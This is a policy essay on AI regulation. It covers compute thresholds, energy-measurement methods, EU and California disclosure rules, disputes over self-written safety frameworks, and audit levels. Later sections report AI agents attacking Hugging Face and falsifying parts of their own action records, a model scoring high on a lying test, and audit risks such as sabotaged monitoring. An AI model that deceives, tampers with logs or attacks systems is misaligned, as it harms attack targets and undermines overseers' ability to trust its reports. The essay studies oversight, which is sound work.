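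There is no good public evidence that AI developers have split projects or kept them just below a compute threshold to avoid disclosure rules, or that data centre operators have done the same with an energy threshold. This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders could hardly detect such avoidance. Developers seldom publish their training compute, and an error of 30% would blur any cluster just below 10^25. The EU's data centre database publishes only aggregate figures, which wouldn't reveal a surprising number of sites at 490 kilowatts.

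A regulator could look for bunching if it had some data from below the compute threshold. For example, a developer whose compute estimate exceeded half the threshold could file only that estimate.

Pressure to move the thresholds themselves is much better documented. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher limit to ease the burden on local companies. The California Assembly recorded that legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold to address opponents' concerns. Raising a threshold exempts many companies at once without requiring any of them to change their models.

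### The case against compute thresholds

Critics have good reason to doubt that training compute will remain a useful filter. As training methods improve, developers need less computing to reach the same level of ability. If the amount halved every year, developers could use 1.25 × 10^24 operations in three years to match a model that takes 10^25 today. If that model's abilities were worrying, the European and American thresholds for serious risk would then miss many models that were just as worrying.

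Distillation makes this worse. Suppose a developer uses the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example to generate a trillion tokens of training data. This takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^23 operations. The developer then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 operations. The small model's total is 2.2 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the European threshold. The 1.09 × 10^25 operations used to train the large model don't count, even though the small model may have acquired many of the large model's skills. New York's legislature originally covered distilled models, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version left them out.

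A developer can also improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers, as GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. A threshold based on training compute would not reflect the difference. A user with enough money could get better performance from a model than its developer did in testing, particularly if the weights are public.

The opposite complaint is that thresholds cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^25 operations, and models that were exceptional when legislators chose the number become ordinary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the European threshold within months.

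### Keeping the filter useful

Lawmakers could update the threshold, but one complaint is a reason to raise it and the other is a reason to lower it. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. If it is meant to cover any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, since such a model doesn't become safer when a better one comes out.

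The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this level isn't fixed. SB 53 also focuses on the most advanced models, but the legislature acknowledges in the bill's findings that less advanced models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need further legislation.

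Threshold updates have been slow. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but two months later Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to a change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's law every year, according to *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues. Regular reviews are sensible, but developers plan large runs months ahead, so regulators should give them notice before a new threshold takes effect.

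A capability test can correct a compute threshold in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is too weak to qualify, but it carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider can't rely on its safeguards to make this case. This is the right choice, because otherwise a flawed safeguard could exempt a model from the assessment that might have found the flaw.

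Capability tests can't replace the compute threshold. They come later and cost more than measuring compute, and their results depend on the model's effort setting, the number of attempts and the software around the model. Companies also set their own capability limits, but a developer that judges whether it has crossed one has an incentive to say it hasn't.

Revenue tests, by contrast, are meant to keep expensive duties away from companies that can't afford them. Revenue is easy to check against audited accounts, but it predicts danger even less well than compute does. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a model with 10^26 operations and still avoid SB 53's framework requirement.

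New York's original bill would have dealt with that case better. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended version replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue test. The weakness of the spending test is that as chips improve, developers can do more training before they reach $100 million. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the run of 10^26 operations in the energy example, which used 69 million chip-hours, would cost about $139 million. If chips did twice as much work for the same price, the run would cost about $69 million and would no longer be enough by itself to bring its developer under the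 law.

A law could also base its main threshold on a developer's total computing instead of a single model's. Any company that used more than a certain amount in a year would have to report on all its powerful models, including distilled ones and those kept for internal use. It could not avoid reporting by dividing the work among several models. OpenAI's final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of its 2024 spending on research computing, so a test based on the total would also reflect far more of what a developer can build.

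A developer-wide threshold would miss a small company that modified someone else's powerful model, so the law would still need a threshold for individual models. The law would also need a way to attribute rented computing to the customer rather than to the cloud company that owns the chips. But a developer-wide threshold would make the energy check easier, because a regulator could compare a developer's total computing with its total electricity use without working out how much electricity each model used.

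## Deciding who writes the measuring rules and the report template

A company that crosses a reporting threshold needs a measuring method and a form to fill in. So far, companies have written much of both. They know their own systems better than anyone else, but they also know which method will make them look best.

### Measuring real services or identical tests

OpenAI's 0.34 Wh, published without a method, is hard to criticize in detail but no easier to check than an outsider's guess.

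Google published its method and proposed it for general use. Elsworth and colleagues believe it can become a consistent standard for companies that run AI at large scale, but they acknowledge that it doesn't meet every aim of earlier studies, such as controlling for hardware differences or being easy to carry out.

AI Energy Score works more like a laboratory test. According to the Sustainable AI Coalition's *A Standardized Approach to Evaluating AI Model Energy Efficiency*, Hugging Face and the software company Salesforce lead the project, in partnership with the AI developer Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University. It covers ten common tasks, such as summarising text and captioning images. Hugging Face explains in the project's documentation that, for each task, every model answers the same 1,000 queries ten times, and that the score is the average energy used.

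| | Google's method | AI Energy Score |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Real prompts from Gemini users | The same 1,000 queries per task |
| Hardware | Whatever Google uses | Nvidia H100 chips |
| Requests processed together | As many as the service handles | One |
| Energy in the headline figure | Chips, other processors and memory, idle machines, building overhead | Chips only |
| Who can repeat the measurement | Google | Anyone with the model and the right chips |

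The biggest difference is in how many requests a chip processes together. Real services group requests into batches, because a chip draws much of its power however many requests it is working on. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts and takes 10 seconds to answer one request alone, or 20 seconds to answer 20 together:

alone: 700 × 10 ÷ 3,600 = 1.94 Wh per request

in a batch: 700 × 20 ÷ 3,600 ÷ 20 = 0.19 Wh per request

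Elsworth and colleagues criticize AI Energy Score on these grounds. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, the Microsoft paper behind the 0.31 Wh estimate, similarly concludes that well-known figures based on unrealistic operating conditions overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. Google and Microsoft both benefit from lower figures, but they are right about batching. Hugging Face also has a good reason for its choice. If testers could pick the batch size, a model might look efficient only because its tester picked a large one.

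Processing one request at a time would do little harm if it raised every model's figure by the same proportion, but batching may help some models more than others. If model A uses 2 Wh per request alone and 0.2 Wh in a batch, while model B uses 1.5 Wh and 0.3 Wh, AI Energy Score would rank B first even though a busy service would use less energy with A.

Google's method favours large companies with steady traffic, which can fill their batches and keep few machines idle. A start-up running the same model would probably report a higher figure. That is fair for measuring how much electricity each service uses, but not for comparing the models' designs. AI Energy Score removes the advantage of scale, but it also leaves out the efficiency of Google's chips, because the official leaderboard excludes results from anything but its standard hardware.

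AI Energy Score also converts its results into stars, but its documentation describes two incompatible ways of doing this. One divides the range of energy use into five equal bands, and the other gives one star to the 20% of models that use the most energy. Suppose nine models use 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 Wh, and a tenth uses 100 Wh. Equal bands would each be about 20 Wh wide, so nine of the ten models would get five stars. If each star rating went to a fifth of the models, only two would get five stars.

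With either method, a model can gain or lose stars at the six-monthly update without any change in its energy use. Ebert and colleagues report that when reasoning models joined the leaderboard in December 2025, the gap between the most and least efficient entries grew from a factor of about 62,000 to about 343,000. Those figures cover all tasks, so the range within a single task was smaller. Still, a rule that allows stars should also require watt-hours to be shown beside them.

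Both methods are useful to a regulator. A customer choosing between models needs every model to be given the same test, while a government planning its electricity supply needs measurements from real services. A single official method would serve one of them badly.

### Europe's missing method

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify how providers should measure the training energy they must document. Euronews (2024) reported that, according to Commission official Irina Orssich, the Act's negotiators had found AI's energy use "hardly possible to measure". Her colleague Kilian Gross said that once the Commission had a method, it could put that method in a delegated act, a binding rule that fills in the details of a law.

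Two years later, the Commission is still working on the method. In April 2026 it opened a consultation for a study of AI's energy use, which could also lead to an energy label, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The consultation, which ran until May 15, covered both training and inference, so the eventual method could be broader than the Act's reporting duty.

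Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission asked developers, companies that deploy AI, and their suppliers how easily they could get the necessary data and which performance indicators would be suitable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, is to publish a summary of the combined answers without quoting anyone. Consulting companies makes sense because they have the data, but a combined summary won't show whether, say, cloud companies argued against counting idle machines. The Commission could at least separate the answers by type of company.

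The EU's Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form in which providers can record energy use, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, objected to the Code's exemption for missing energy data, arguing that it violated the Act and made the energy disclosure duty unenforceable.

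Lagodinsky took his complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* explains that the Commission had told him it could decide only whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on February 19, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) reports that she closed it in October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data.

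Lagodinsky's argument is strong because the Act accepts estimates based on computing, so a provider that rents its chips and has no meter readings can usually still estimate its energy use. The dispute also shows that the people who draft a form can weaken a law without amending it. To prevent this, a law could state that a form may add to the law's requirements but not remove any, and name an official who can correct a single field on the form.

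In the long run, European standards bodies may write the measuring method. According to the Commission's account, published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission requests a standard, one or more of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write it, and the Commission reviews the result before officially recognising it. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, notes that the Act specifies no measuring method until standards exist, and that the Commission must report on progress by August 2, 2028.

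Critics doubt that these bodies are independent enough. A complaint to the European Ombudsman argued that big technology companies dominated the committee writing the AI standards, and that the public could not see its membership or minutes. In a reply published by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that most participants came from industry. It argued that standards are highly technical and need industry's input, and pointed to funding for experts from universities, civil society and small companies.

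Technical knowledge is a good reason to have companies on the committee, but it doesn't explain why they need a majority or why the minutes are secret. On November 27, 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Other organisations are writing their own standards. An overview from the G7 French Presidency (2026) lists one from ETSI and the International Telecommunication Union that covers a model's full life cycle, including raw materials, and one from the engineering association IEEE that covers training and inference. A law should name one standard for each purpose, because many companies would choose the most flattering one if allowed to choose.

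The Commission has made more progress with buildings. By October 2026 it had proposed a common rating scheme for data centres, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Data centres are easier to rate than models because a site has its own electricity meter, while a model may share its chips with many other models.

### Model cards without fixed fields

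In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document stating what a model is for, how its developer tested it, and how well it works for different groups of people. Today's cards for the most advanced models can run to hundreds of pages and cover dangers such as biological weapons, but developers still choose most of the headings.

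Without fixed fields, readers may not notice a missing result. Google published no prompt-injection success rates for its Gemini 3 models, but a reader would learn this only by looking for them. If every card had a field for prompt injection, Google would have had to leave it visibly blank or explain why it had no result.

Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in their 2025 index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. A model trained on a test's questions may reproduce memorized answers and so look more capable than it is. The same overlap could make a model look safer on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests. Outsiders can't correct for this without the training data, so a form should include a direct question about the overlap.

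The index provides some evidence that templates work. It has 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory answer. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The average score rose from 37 to 58. Companies apparently gave information in response to specific questions that they had not given under a general expectation of openness. They took part voluntarily, though, so the effect on a reluctant developer might be smaller.

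IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the index in 2025 and met six indicators that no other company did, which suggests that companies can answer most of its questions. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, and may give away less by answering than a developer competing to build the most powerful model.

Researchers have also written a template for reporting dangerous-capability tests. STREAM, a standard published in 2025, covers tests of chemical and biological risks. Developers who follow it describe how a test relates to a real threat, how they graded the answers, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, how people perform on the same test, and how they interpreted the results.

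STREAM lets the developer choose the test, which is sensible because tests go out of date much faster than the questions a reader should ask about them. But two developers could complete a STREAM report perfectly and still have results that nobody can compare, because they used different tests. An energy form can go further and require one number in an agreed unit.

Fixed fields can also encourage developers to write the minimum in each box and ignore dangers the form doesn't list. The form should end with an open question about other material risks. It should also accept "not tested" if the developer gives a reason, because an admitted gap is more useful to readers than a vague paragraph.

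### Four disputes over self-written safety rules

SB 53 leaves much of a safety framework's content to the developer, so each developer writes its own rules, interprets them first, and can change them. Gallagher describes disputes over how OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have used that freedom. Her employer, the Midas Project, made the accusations in these disputes, so the companies' replies deserve particular attention.

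In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability under its framework. The Midas Project claimed that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that the framework was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require the safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

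OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that its internal experts agreed, but it acknowledged having no definitive test. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

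Even if OpenAI always intended this interpretation, it published the clarification in the safety report that accompanied the model, so readers had no chance to object before the release. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often interpret it against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. A disclosure law could apply the same principle to safety frameworks, unless the developer had published its interpretation before testing the model.

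xAI's dispute was over a number. In August 2025 its framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. xAI could also have written an exception for coding models into the framework a week earlier. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI did not violate it.

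xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but she also describes it as just below the limit, which makes sense only if it is the rate of lying. The score is weak evidence that the model met the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move it by about three percentage points in either direction. The limit was also lenient, since it allowed xAI to release a model that lied in almost half the cases.

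Anthropic's disputes are about which promises should bind a company. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out safeguards for particular capabilities and committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not meet them. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher says the new framework defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

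There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that made its most ambitious plans legally binding would take on a risk that its vaguer competitors avoided, and it might then write less ambitious plans. This is also a serious criticism of the law, because developers who must follow whatever they write are safest writing very little. OpenAI's framework was at least specific enough for critics to accuse the company of a violation.

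In February 2026, Anthropic also removed the commitment to pause from its voluntary policy. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

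Karnofsky was defending the change, but his account is credible because it describes a weakness in a policy he helped to write. The pressure exists whenever a developer runs and interprets a test that could force it to stop work, even if a government wrote the rule. Removing the pause means an honest result does the developer less harm, but it also gives the result less effect. A rule that keeps serious consequences therefore needs someone other than the developer to judge the result.

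Energy reporting creates much less of this pressure. A high energy figure may embarrass Google, but it doesn't stop Google from releasing a model. If lawmakers capped energy use per prompt, the method for measuring it would probably become as contentious as a safety framework.

### An independent author

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, considers it a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe technical standards. As Gallagher summarizes his argument, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. OpenAI's jump from about 8% to 63% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 between July and September 2026 supports this argument. If a legislature had proposed 50% as a danger level in the spring, a model would probably have passed it before the debate ended.

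Ball's argument is strong against putting test scores in a statute, but much weaker as a defence of letting each company write its own rules. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what a sentence meant, and xAI and its critics disagreed about which products a limit covered. Neither dispute arose because the technology had outpaced the rule. An outside rule-writer could have required both companies to define their terms before release.

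Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write technical standards and suggests following the example of financial accounting. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private nonprofit with technical expertise, writes the accounting rules for public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees FASB. Companies can comment on a proposed rule, but they can't adopt their own definition of profit.

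FASB's independence has also had limits. In the 1990s it proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense. Companies and members of Congress objected, and FASB settled for disclosure in the notes to the accounts. It did not require companies to expense the options until 2004. An AI standards board would face similar pressure, so it would need secure funding, such as a compulsory fee on the companies it covers.

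A board might also be slow. Europe still has no method for measuring AI's energy use, and the GHG Protocol doesn't expect to publish its revised standard until late 2028. AI Energy Score can update its leaderboard every six months partly because it has no legal force, so it attracts less lobbying.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed another solution, which they call regulatory markets. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Competition could make the standards better and faster to update. But if developers chose and paid their own regulator, they would have an incentive to pick a lenient one. Banks had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they could take their mortgage bonds to whichever agency offered the best rating. To prevent this, the government would have to assign the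 regulators or check their results closely.

The comparison with accounting fails where experts don't know what to measure. FASB can argue about when a sale becomes revenue, but everyone agrees that revenue is an amount of money. An AI board would have to decide which laboratory tests predict real harm, and experts disagree about that. If the board chose badly, every developer would make the same mistake, whereas separate company frameworks at least allow several approaches.

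A board could start with rules that don't depend on settling that disagreement, such as how to report the number of attempts, the software around the model, the version tested and any overlap between the test and the training data. The law would set the topics every report must cover. The board would keep a list of acceptable tests, revise it every six months and publish companies' objections. A developer could use a different test if it explained why and also reported results from the listed one.

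The United States has no such board for AI, and the federal government is not planning one. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal minimum standards for safety frameworks. Until a board exists, states could limit how developers change their own rules. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The law could instead require notice 30 days before a change that weakens a commitment takes effect. A developer could then still revise its framework as the technology changed, but it could not relax a rule on the day it released a model that would have broken it.

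## Checking what companies report

A company can use an approved form and method and still report incorrect information, by mistake or on purpose. Outsiders can check an energy figure in several ways, but few of these checks have an equivalent for safety disclosures.

### Five ways to check an energy figure

The table ranks the methods by how much they reveal about the energy one prompt uses. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama.

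| Method | Energy per prompt | A site's total energy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own meters | Direct measurement | Direct measurement | Outsiders have to trust the company |
| Laboratory tests on open models | Measurement under test conditions | Nothing | A real service may run the model differently |
| Outside calculators | Estimate from assumptions | Nothing | Outsiders can't test the assumptions for a closed model |
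| Facility surveys | Nothing | Measurement, if operators answer honestly | The figures describe the previous year |
| Satellite and grid data | Nothing | Estimate | They show capacity better than actual use |

The company's meters rank first, even though they are the least independent source, because they measure energy use. An auditor can largely fix the lack of independence by inspecting the meters, but a calculator's results would still depend on assumptions after an audit.

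The two test methods that Elsworth and colleagues compared give energy estimates that differ about sixfold for the same Llama model, and estimates from footprint calculators differ by up to 58-fold. The sixfold gap is easier to resolve, because anyone with the right chips can rerun both tests and find which setting causes it. Averaging the calculators' estimates wouldn't help. If one gave 0.1 Wh and another 5.8 Wh, the average would be 2.95 Wh, about half the higher estimate and almost 30 times the lower one.

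A site's total electricity use is much easier to check. The power usually comes through a utility's meter, so the utility has a record too. Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026) reports that data centres' share of the state's electricity use rose from about 3% to about 23% within a decade, and that they account for 96% of the growth in its power sales since 2020.

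Researchers can also estimate the electricity use of many sites at once. According to Fortune, a Harvard-led team estimated that 403 large US data centres use about 82 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 23 megawatts each. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), which appears to be an earlier version of the study, gave the sites an average capacity of 40 megawatts. If both figures are right, the sites ran at a little under 60% of capacity, so estimating their electricity use from capacity alone would greatly overstate it.

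Between the two versions, the estimated share of US electricity fell by about a seventh, while the carbon estimate halved. Guidi and colleagues estimated that the sites used at least 2.10% of US electricity and produced more than 52 million tons of carbon dioxide. EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026) gives the newer carbon figure as 25.7 million metric tons. In the earlier version, the sites' power was 52% more carbon-intensive than the US average of 369 grams per kilowatt-hour. The newer totals imply about 313 grams, 15% below that average. A regulator could reasonably rely on this kind of study for electricity, but not yet for carbon.

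None of these methods can turn a site's total into energy per prompt, because only the company knows how it divides its machines among services and how many prompts it answers. Suppose a data centre draws 50 megawatts, or 1,200 megawatt-hours a day. If a chatbot uses 20% of that and answers a billion prompts a day, each prompt takes 0.24 Wh. If it uses 40% and answers half a billion, each takes 0.96 Wh. The utility's meter would show 50 megawatts in both cases.

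The site's total energy use can still set an upper limit on the energy used per prompt. If the company published its count of a billion prompts a day, that site could account for at most 1.2 Wh per prompt, so a claim of 2 Wh would have to be wrong. This is another reason to require companies to publish the number of prompts.

### The proposed US survey

The United States has no measured total for its data centres' electricity use. The main national estimate, in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), comes from a model that combines equipment shipments with assumptions about how much power each device uses. It projects that data centres will use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%.

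The Energy Information Administration (EIA) wants to replace such estimates with figures for individual sites. In the notice for its proposed survey, the EIA states that no existing source comprehensively measures data centres' energy use, according to Voltgrid News. The survey, Form EIA-872, would collect each site's energy consumption and its "energy-related physical and operational characteristics". The EIA expects each response to take a little under nine hours. It plans to run the survey in 2027, covering 2026, and to publish only combined results.

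The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) ran three voluntary pilot studies, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centres in those places and asked each to report on at least one site (EIA, 2026). In an April 2026 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA described the pilots as the cheapest way to learn which questions would work in a mandatory survey, which it said it planned to develop.

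The November notice leaves open whether companies would have to answer. A voluntary survey would be much weaker, because the operators with the most embarrassing figures would have the most reason not to reply. The agency could partly check the answers against the electricity sales data it already collects from utilities. But the survey covers buildings, so it could not confirm or refute a per-prompt figure like Google's 0.24 Wh.

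### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants check company reports at two levels. For limited assurance, an auditor mainly questions staff and looks for figures that don't fit together, such as a data centre whose reported electricity use fell while its number of servers doubled. The auditor then states that they found nothing to suggest the report is materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to affect a reader's decisions.

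Reasonable assurance takes more work than limited assurance. The auditor compares the reported totals with a sample of utility bills, checks that the meters are accurate and repeats some of the calculations. The conclusion is also stronger, because the auditor states that the report is correct in all material respects. An auditor can still miss a clever fraud with either kind of check.

California uses both levels in SB 253, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act (2023), but neither in SB 53.

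| | SB 253, climate reports | SB 53, AI safety reports |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | US companies doing business in California with revenue above $1 billion | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million |
| Subject | Greenhouse gas emissions | Catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them |
| Method | Greenhouse Gas Protocol | The developer's own framework |
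| Outside check | Limited assurance from 2026, reasonable assurance from 2030 | No compulsory audit, but developers must describe the role of any outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $500,000 a year | $1 million per violation |

The assurance dates for SB 253 apply to emissions from a company's own operations and from the electricity it buys. Companies start reporting supply-chain emissions a year later, in 2027, and need no assurance for them before 2030. The California Air Resources Board, which runs the programme, set August 10, 2026 as the first reporting deadline but told companies it would not require assurance for that first report.

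This order makes sense because companies and auditors can practice on the simplest figures before the stricter standard applies. An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have phased in yearly independent audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed them before the bill passed.

Copying SB 253's timetable into SB 53 would not be enough. An emissions auditor can compare a company's figures with a method that someone else wrote, but an auditor under SB 53 could check only whether the developer had followed its own framework. If xAI had hired an auditor for Grok 4.1 Thinking, the auditor could have confirmed that the model's score of 49% was below xAI's limit of 50%, but could not have objected that the limit was far too high. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may have the same weakness. Auditors should therefore also be free to criticise the framework.

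### Four levels of safety audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers. Each level indicates how much the auditor saw and how far readers can rely on the conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor queries the model with and without its filters and reads some internal documents | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
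| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, interviews with staff | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its own release procedure | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to every model and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion among several parties |
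| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways to cheat |

Readers can easily take an AAL-1 conclusion to mean more than it does. The auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, and finding no evidence of problems in three weeks falls far short of showing that a system is safe.

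AAL-2 is much more useful for the problems companies' safety reports have already had. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, which can expose a developer that published only its best results. The auditor also checks that the tested model is the one the public uses. That check would have settled the argument over which model was behind Google's Deep Think in February 2026.

At AAL-3, auditors would track where all of a company's computing power went, so a secret training run would show up as unaccounted-for computing power. Electricity records could help because a hidden run still draws power, although auditors would miss a small one because they wouldn't know exactly how efficiently the chips were working.

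Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year with some investment. They thought the two highest levels might become feasible during 2027 but called the dates uncertain. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could sell such audits, so they have an interest in creating demand. Brundage and colleagues are also frank about what each level would miss.

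They also want an audit's conclusion to lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially. Financial auditors rarely face this problem, because last year's revenue doesn't change after the audit. A safety auditor may spend months on a model that its developer updates before the audit ends.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much access an outside reviewer can get today. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two of its employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

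| METR could | METR could not |
|---|---|
| Read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning | Question the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Read more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged | Search OpenAI's systems directly |
| Interview nine OpenAI researchers in some depth | Assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes |
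| Ask for more data | Publish non-public information that OpenAI wanted to redact |

METR planned a two-day visit, during which it worked from about 285 records that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied a much larger set. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that had sent each one. It concluded that the agents in its records had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

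This is a good test for selective disclosure because if a company withheld awkward records, some messages would have no recorded sender. A safety rule could require auditors to run a similar test wherever two sets of records should match.

The records were harder to trust than electricity bills. Agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of them, and METR could not rule out more serious tampering that left no trace. Many records were too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR caught the model making errors, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and acknowledged that it might have missed deliberate deception.

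The investigation went deeper than an AAL-1 audit in some respects, since METR read the agents' unedited reasoning. But it covered one incident, mostly over a single week, and OpenAI set the dates. It is strong evidence of what the agents did, but it can't support any conclusion about whether OpenAI could now contain a similar model.

OpenAI's control over access also affected the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledged that its worry that companies might stop inviting investigators influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary.

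The criticism of the arrangement is fair, though OpenAI gave METR far more than any law required. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. A law could require a short factual investigation soon after a serious incident and a longer one into its causes.

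### Evaluators inside AI companies

In its November 2026 report, the Carnegie group that includes Ziosi concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. The group calls the law's approach "trust but verify", but the state can verify little of what companies report without enough capable evaluators.

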